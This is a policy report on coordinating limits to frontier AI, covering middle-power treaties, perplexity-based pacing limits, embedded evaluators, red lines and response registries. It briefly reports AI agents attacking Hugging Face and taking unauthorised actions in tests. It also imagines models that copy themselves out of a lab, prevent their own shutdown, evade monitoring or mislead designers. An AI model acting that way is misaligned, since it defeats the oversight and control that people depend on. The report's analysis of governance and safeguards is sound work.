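Even the wording on verification varies between versions. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French president's office, and the Dutch version add verification to that list, but no version explains what would be verified.

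OpenAI and Anthropic signed, although the US government did not. Bessent took part in the discussion, while Google, Meta and China stayed out. The two companies' membership gives the signatory governments contact with people who build frontier models, which a coalition of middle powers would otherwise lack. But their participation is voluntary, and if either company withdrew, no signatory government could compel it to keep its commitments, except perhaps as a condition of selling in that country.

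### A middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

Under a proposal that goes much further than any of these arrangements, middle powers would sign a binding treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, and would not wait for either country to cooperate.

The case for a coalition starts with countries that can neither compete in the AI race nor persuade the leaders to stop. Such a country may ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty afterwards, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". This is a poor bet, because the country cannot enforce the winner's promises and must also trust the superpower to keep control of its own AI. If middle powers cannot expect a good outcome from the race, they share an interest in preventing it.

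The designers also think that waiting would be fatal. They expect that whoever fully automates AI research will have a lead that only grows, whereas two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely. The coalition would therefore have to act before anyone fully automates AI research, and it would do so in four stages.

1. **Signature.** The treaty takes effect only when its signatories represent at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, governments can show that they are willing without paying the costs or provoking anyone.
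2. **Trade restrictions.** Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons offer precedents for treating outsiders differently.
3. **Escalating penalties.** If an outsider pursues more dangerous AI research without accepting verification, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
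4. **Self-defence.** Members recognise the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and in extreme cases may claim a right to defend themselves against it.

The treaty would specify each red line and the response to crossing it in advance, and all members would act together. Outsiders would know how members would respond to a breach, and could not retaliate against a single country for acting first. Trade restrictions would make joining steadily more attractive. If one superpower joined, the other would face almost the whole world economy alone, so each might prefer to join first.

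This treaty is Nordhaus's club with much harsher penalties, and its condition for taking effect addresses the weakness in the ten-country example, where a club of fewer than five collapses. The population threshold is much harder to meet than the output threshold. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together account for roughly 30% of the world's output but only about 9% of its people. The treaty could not take effect without India or several other large developing countries, which so far have shown more interest in gaining access to AI than in restricting it. The nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories represent about 14% of output and 4% of the population, and they signed something far less demanding.

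The trade restrictions would also hurt members from the first day, since most of the best AI services come from outside the coalition. The last stage, the threat of force, is the most doubtful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this covers even an imminent attack. The case for self-defence against a training run is much weaker. The main targets also have nuclear weapons, so they might not believe the threat, and if they did, they might strike first.

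### Pressure on one member at a time

Critics of the proposal point out that Washington could target members individually, offering one better terms or threatening another until leaving early looked attractive. China has its own ways of pressuring members. Under the proposal, members would share the losses from retaliation, but a superpower can choose penalties that are hard to share, such as withdrawing a security guarantee, which no fund can easily replace.

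Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes how the American government might respond to a far milder effort, meant only to build up middle powers' own AI capacity. The government could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten cloud contract terms, use security relationships to discourage participation, or invoke tariff powers that cover semiconductors.

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI growth in June. According to the draft, signing Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica. Brookings notes that the draft never names China, so the same words could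 apply to a coalition that has nothing to do with Beijing. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

One of the treaty's designers concedes that its first version did not address pressure on individual members, and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but considers members' conviction more important. A government that joined for superficial reasons would be easy to tempt away, but one whose leaders believe that superintelligence would at best end their state's independence has little to gain from a trade deal. Critics also warn that leaders in Washington or Beijing who expect superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get it. The reply is that sanctions might still slow their programmes and give the coalition time to prepare military deterrence.

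The appeal to conviction is reasonable, but few governments hold that belief today, and it would have to survive elections in every important member state. Heavy penalties for leaving would also mean punishing a friendly country that was already under pressure from a superpower. Compensation and emergency supplies would probably keep more members than punishment would, though they would cost the other members more.

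### Bargaining for access instead

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests a gentler use of the same leverage. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that this will leave middle powers poor and defenceless by comparison. Its plan relies on the fact that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China.

In the first stage, allies keep supplying chips and chip-making equipment. In return, they demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They make themselves hard to cut off by hosting secure data centres, using AI widely and investing in its developers. If Washington still refuses, they need a credible alternative, which only China has. Forethought admits that threatening to sell chips to China instead is far outside what governments now consider. Later, allies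 might ask for the ability to disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

The second stage applies if the United States pulls ahead anyway. Middle powers would demand a slowdown and insist that any superintelligence refuse to help its owner crush other countries. That refusal would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to establish that no group of people, even with the army and other AI systems on their side, could ever override the superintelligence. By then the United States would also have handed it a great deal of political power, which resembles the outcome that people worried about loss of control want to avoid.

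The first stage is more practical, but it does little to reduce existential risk directly. It keeps chips flowing to the leading developers and adds data centres, and a threat to change sides could intensify the race between the United States and China. Forethought accepts that its plan might bring superintelligence sooner, and that a world with more strong powers may see more war and racing. In the plan's favour, strong middle powers could later press both countries to slow down, and one country's political failure would be less likely to affect everyone.

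Brookings would put building capacity first and opposes any use of supply positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and testing, and promise to buy one another's AI for hospitals, railways and power grids. The aim is to have enough choice that no supplier can dictate terms. The programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing public funds can provide. Some dependence would also remain. For example, a Japanese project to build AI for robots plans to use about 27,500 American chips.

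Liu, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, likewise thinks that national self-reliance is an illusion. She favours small coalitions whose members make different parts of the same product. In her example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms each supply part of the technology that uses light to connect AI chips, so no single country can easily coerce the others.

The choice between these strategies depends a good deal on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it is only a few years away, a capacity programme will finish too late, and middle powers will have to bargain with what they already control. If it is decades away, an embargo would impose large costs long before it was needed, and could push outsiders to replace the machines that give the coalition its leverage. A government unsure of the timing can reasonably begin with testing, joint purchasing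 and an agreement on compensation, since a tougher coalition would need all of these too. But access to AI does not guarantee safety, since a country with excellent terms from an American supplier can still suffer if that supplier loses control of its AI.

### Signs that a coalition is failing

Beyond issuing statements, a working coalition can name the models it has tested, the people who tested them and the budget that paid for the work. For the Paris Call, the first thing to check is the public repository. If it is empty after a year, or holds only material that companies had already published, the evaluation commitment has failed, even if another summit attracts more signatories.

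Coalition members may want to exempt their own firms. Canada, France and Britain each have AI companies that they would like to see grow, and Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia all signed in Paris. An exemption may be sensible if it covers every small or low-risk model. It is a bad sign if the threshold is just above the size of a member's largest model, or if the phrase "as appropriate" lets a national champion choose its own evaluator. Favoring members' firms in these ways will give Washington and Beijing a good argument for exempting theirs.

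A coalition without a frontier developer in any member state can still develop tests or share warnings, provided that someone gives it access to the models. To limit dangerous development, it needs either a member that can legally bind a frontier developer or control over something developers can't replace. A coalition that has neither after several years should stop presenting itself as a limit on frontier AI and spend its money on research and defences, which it can pursue without anyone else's permission.

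## Coordinating through companies and scientists

The companies that build frontier models already have access to them, whereas a coalition of middle powers has to ask for it. Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a common test or a delay without waiting for a parliament or foreign ministry. Scientists control much less, but they can talk to colleagues in a rival country without committing their governments to anything.

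Private networks, like governments, find it easiest to share warnings and testing methods. Agreeing on a common limit on what companies build is much harder, but some companies began to discuss one in the second half of 2026.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and risk management, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

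A company gives up little by sharing flaws and attacks, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Sharing news of a capability is more sensitive because competitors learn what is possible. The exchange is private, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or whether a warning has ever changed a company's decision. The agreement doesn't require any company to stop building a model. All six companies are American, so a warning meant for a Chinese developer would have to go through another channel.

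### From a staff statement to a proposed limit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of competing laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

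The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated research. They wanted to be able to slow AI development but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They also disagreed among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. The statement was therefore not a staff revolt.

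The US government did not take up the idea of new global governance, and attention returned to the companies. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately agree on a pacing framework, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

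On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people need such limits to keep control, but also that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

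Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit.

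### What perplexity measures

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

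log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. With three tokens and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or about 0.92. The perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

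To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model must have learned something about how proofs and programs work. Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from progress in this kind of prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

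There may not be much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old pace, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. If negotiators set a limit close to the current frontier, companies could pass it before anyone had agreed how to check it.

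Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this problem. The companies would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI tested on its own code, which it can hardly share with competitors, and a model that had seen the text in training would score misleadingly well. A neutral evaluator would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

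### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would miss much of what makes recent models capable. The table compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability scores. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) report these scores.

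| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3, so better at prediction | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that pretraining scores also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress between them.

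Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as strong. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

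He would therefore track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to reduce to one number. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for "other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less about the principle than they appear to in the exchange.

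Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that the capability of open-weight reasoning models rises 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it does at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and compute into other methods, such as reinforcement learning. But a slowdown of a third or a quarter could still be worth having while the companies work out better measures, provided that the shift to reinforcement learning doesn't make the models more dangerous.

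### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Someone outside the company would have to check any limit. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It also gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

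OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) states that all four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can also require METR to leave out certain sensitive information, but cannot veto its conclusions.

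The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

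But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern in a race. METR was able to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders still have to take its word for the estimate. They would have to take less on trust if METR only had to confirm that a company was below an agreed limit, because a yes-or-no answer reveals few secrets.

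Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks such arrangements will fail because the industry is supervising itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators to earn far less than the engineers they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also notes that Amodei's proposals would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic could revise those practices when they became inconvenient.

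Part of this criticism can be answered, since METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and a company may benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. But evaluators still feel the pull of better-paid jobs, and the company can still end their access. A law could solve much of both problems if it required embedded evaluators, paid for them from a common levy and gave a regulator the right to act on their reports. One government could pass such a law alone. Until then, evaluators can tell the public when a company breaks a promise, but they can't prevent it.

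### Scientists who talk across the divide

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. They have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
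- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The scientists met again in Venice that September, where they asked for emergency plans and research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The red lines gained supporters, and in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, but the scientists' agreement set no consequence for crossing it.

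The meetings may still help prepare official talks. Washington and Beijing have a channel for AI incidents but no public definition of one, and scientists who have already agreed on what a dangerous system does could draft a definition for both sides. The Pugwash conferences are a precedent. American and Soviet scientists discussed there how to detect nuclear tests before their governments signed the partial test ban of 1963, though it is hard to say how much those discussions contributed. Scientists today are also further from the decisions, because companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and academics don't run frontier training.

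### A registry of emergency plans

Companies' safety policies mostly aim to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that they leave a "coordination gap": a company may have decided when to withhold a model, but nobody knows how its competitors, cloud providers and governments would act together if something went wrong. The Hugging Face case is a small example. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

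Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations file their emergency plans before they need them. A basic version has four parts:

1. **A set of scenarios.** Independent experts choose them and describe the possible harm. One might be a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
2. **Willing filers.** AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies each write down what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
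3. **A reviewing body.** It compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. **Regular exercises.** The participants talk through a scenario together and correct their plans.

In a hypothetical case, a stolen model is running on rented computers in three countries. The developer's plan relies on the cloud providers shutting it down within an hour, but one provider's plan requires a court order, and another's requires the developer to prove first that the model is dangerous. The registry lets the reviewers find this conflict before an emergency, when the companies would otherwise discover it.

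In the full version, a public authority would run the registry and reward good plans, for example with easier access to government contracts. Participants might post bonds and lose them if they failed to act as promised. But a few companies and cloud providers, or two friendly governments, could start with the basic version. Their procedures only have to be compatible, so a Chinese registry could later exchange scenarios with an American one even if neither shared its members' detailed plans.

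Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file impressive plans they can't carry out, that the experts may prepare for the wrong disasters, and that companies may influence the choice of scenarios. More fundamentally, a registry helps only while people can still contain the damage. A good plan for shutting down a model is worth little if the model can prevent the shutdown. A registry is cheap enough to be worth setting up, but it can't replace a limit on dangerous development.

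### Competition law, defection and China

Companies that agree on such a limit may break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. A joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel, and good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety. Sharing warnings or jointly asking the government for a rule is much less risky. In Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, laboratories adopt the common limits individually. That may help, but a court could still infer an agreement if the companies had plainly coordinated their promises. A statute that required or permitted the limit would be safer.

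Each company would also gain by breaking the limit while its competitors kept it, for the reasons the race models describe. Perplexity makes this easier because a company can disguise its score, and it might comply with its public models while running a stronger one internally. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all developers pause related work when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such opinion makes a broken promise harder to defend, but it doesn't remove the commercial gain. Embedded evaluators who can see internal models are a better protection, and making compliance a condition of government contracts would be better still.

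The largest gap in these proposals is the absence of Chinese developers. None of the ten companies named in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* is Chinese, and neither Pachocki's nor Kaplan's proposal has a published Chinese counterpart. If the American companies slowed down alone, their Chinese competitors, which release many of their models as open weights, could catch up. This would matter less if the limit applied only at the frontier and the American companies were far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. They could also invite Chinese companies to use the same tests without joining the agreement. They could build on the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. A private agreement can therefore begin in one country, but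 its members should decide at the start how large a Chinese advance would end it, so that none of them can cite China whenever the limit becomes inconvenient.

Someone following these efforts can look for the following signs.

| Arrangement | Sign that it works | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Common limit on capability | A published number, and a named body that measures it | New scores appear, but each company chooses its own test |
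| Embedded evaluators | They report a breach, and the company changes course | Redactions grow, or a company ends access after a critical report |
| Warnings between companies | Several developers repair the same flaw together | Victims still learn of attacks before developers do |
| Scientists' dialogues | Officials adopt a definition the scientists drafted | Chinese participants stop coming, or each statement repeats the last |
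| Response registry | Exercises lead participants to rewrite their plans | Plans arrive, but nobody rehearses them |

The common limit will be tested first. If the companies have not agreed on a first number by the time log-perplexity falls below 0.68, they will already have passed the range that worried Pachocki in November. A government that had relied on their agreement would then need to set a limit by law or prepare for models that none of the companies had agreed to hold back.

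## Relying on a single institution

A voluntary limit is fragile partly because each company measures its own models and keeps its own secrets. A single body could do both for all of them. Its proponents may mean a laboratory that develops the most advanced AI itself, an inspectorate that licenses and checks other laboratories, or a centre of expertise whose tests everyone trusts. A government can support one of these and oppose the others, because they need very different amounts of money and power.

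| | Laboratory | Inspectorate | Centre of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could found it if the great powers disagree | One great power, alone or with allies, or a group of middle powers | A coalition, or one government with legal power over developers | One government or a non-profit organisation |
| Authority it needs | To build frontier AI and, in strict versions, to be the only one allowed to | To enter sites, demand data, refuse licences and stop training | Access to models, but no power to stop anyone |
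| Who pays | Member states, shareholders or a defence ministry | Member states, or developers through fees and levies | Taxpayers or donors |
| Rough yearly cost | Tens of billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions | Tens of millions |

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that middle powers can build a large laboratory without a superpower. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. A "CERN for AI" would pool money, chips and researchers in the same way. Its founders would not need any great power's consent, because it would have no authority over anyone else's laboratory.

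CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, a tiny fraction of what the largest cloud companies spend on data centres. CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A frontier AI laboratory that followed the publication rule would give its discoveries to competitors and release any dangerous model to everyone. A joint laboratory that tried to catch up with OpenAI would mostly add another team to the race. The CERN model is better suited to safety research, where publication helps.

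Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023 to end the race to develop advanced AI. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop this technology. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, jointly support the consortium and share its benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether governments would accept the ban or which laws would enforce it. Without American and Chinese agreement, the ban would cover hardly any of the companies building frontier AI.

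A venture led by one state would be easier to start. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with an American company, Comsat, holding about 61% of the shares. Members' votes were proportional to their shares, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, so Comsat could not take them alone. A later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. In a similar AI venture, the United States might hold the largest share and supply most of the compute, while allies paid for the rest and received votes, access and part of the profits.

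This gives the leading state a reason to share some power. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems did little harm, but two blocs that each pooled resources to reach superintelligence first could be very dangerous. The junior partners' votes might also stop mattering once the leader had an AI that made it stronger than all of them combined.

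### A single national project

A state can run a national project without any other state's agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The US government could put the leading companies' frontier work under one command and pay for it from the defence budget.

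The best argument for merging a bloc's AI companies into a single project is that it removes the race between them. But a government could get much of the same benefit by regulating the companies instead. In Gan's model, the three companies become much safer under a common rule while staying separate.

A merger may also make the race with other countries more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging five moderately hostile teams into two cuts the chance of disaster roughly in half when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, provided the teams don't become more hostile. But if the two remaining teams are national projects that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, nearly all of that gain disappears.

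Several companies can also refuse a government's request more easily than one project can. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the American defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Forethought describes a government threat to destroy the company because it would not let its AI carry out legal mass surveillance. Anthropic had other customers and could go to court. The head of a national project who refused the same request would probably be replaced by someone more willing.

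Supporters of a single project expect better security, while critics expect a single target for theft, and both may be right. If spies had an independent 10% chance each year (an invented figure) of stealing the best model from each of five companies, their chance of robbing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project that was no easier to rob would cut this to 10%. Concentration would make theft more likely only if the larger prize attracted enough extra effort to raise the chance above 41%. But a successful thief would get everything, including ideas that the companies used to hide from one another. Despite the Manhattan Project's extreme secrecy, Soviet spies obtained the design of its plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

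### The Baruch Plan

An inspectorate lets others build, and it checks what they do. The main precedent is a 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control, made when no other country had the bomb.

A committee under Dean Acheson, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, concluded that inspection alone would fail. If governments ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove what each plant's output was for. The committee therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous step. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would only need to find the mine.

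Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, and controls would follow.

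The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed in the Security Council. Each side had asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they could inspect anything. Moscow also expected that, without a veto, the American majority in the UN would outvote it on every penalty. A better sequence might not have been enough, because Stalin already had his own bomb programme and the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations.

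An AI authority would have the same problem with the order of steps. The leading state would have to give up its lead before it could be sure that others had stopped, and the other states would have to admit inspectors while the leader still had better models. The authority would also have to control model weights, which are far easier to hide than a uranium mine.

### What the atomic energy agency could do

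The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role and owns no mines. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they can measure, install cameras and seals, and report discrepancies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support an agency that mainly inspected other countries.

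In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, but it could not stop the country from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. The agency had also missed a secret programme in Iraq because inspectors mostly visited the sites that Iraq declared. It discovered the programme's scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. An additional protocol has since given inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The agency still cannot punish violations itself and can only refer them to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response.

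An AI inspectorate would have less to measure than a nuclear one. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a plant that makes it is hard to disguise, whereas a data centre can train a dangerous model one week and serve customers the next. The inspectorate could license large training runs, count chips and examine logs. But if algorithms become more efficient, a developer could reach the same capability with a smaller, unregistered cluster.

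A founding coalition could give such a body compulsory powers only within the members' own territory. Elsewhere, members could supply chips only to buyers who admit the body's inspectors, but this would work only if those buyers could not get equivalent chips from anyone else. The United States could start alone because most frontier developers are subject to its law, though the executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licences.

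Money would be less of a problem. The IAEA's regular budget is about €400 million a year. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, funded itself in the 1950s with a levy on coal and steel production, normally capped at 1%. A 1% levy on the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to invest in 2026 would raise more than $5 billion. But a coalition without the United States could collect the levy only on what companies spend in its member countries.

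### How one institute's mandate changed

A centre of expertise is the easiest kind of institution to found, and Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the closest thing to a trusted one. In April 2026 it found that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August the institute's testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use the institute's testing software, Inspect.

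The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, The Independent reports. The next government renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes would handle. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the interior ministry.

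The change did little harm to work on existential risk. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and he warned in a letter to the committee that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But he had announced the new remit at a security conference in Munich ten days before he wrote the letter, and a later minister could drop loss of control from the remit just as quickly.

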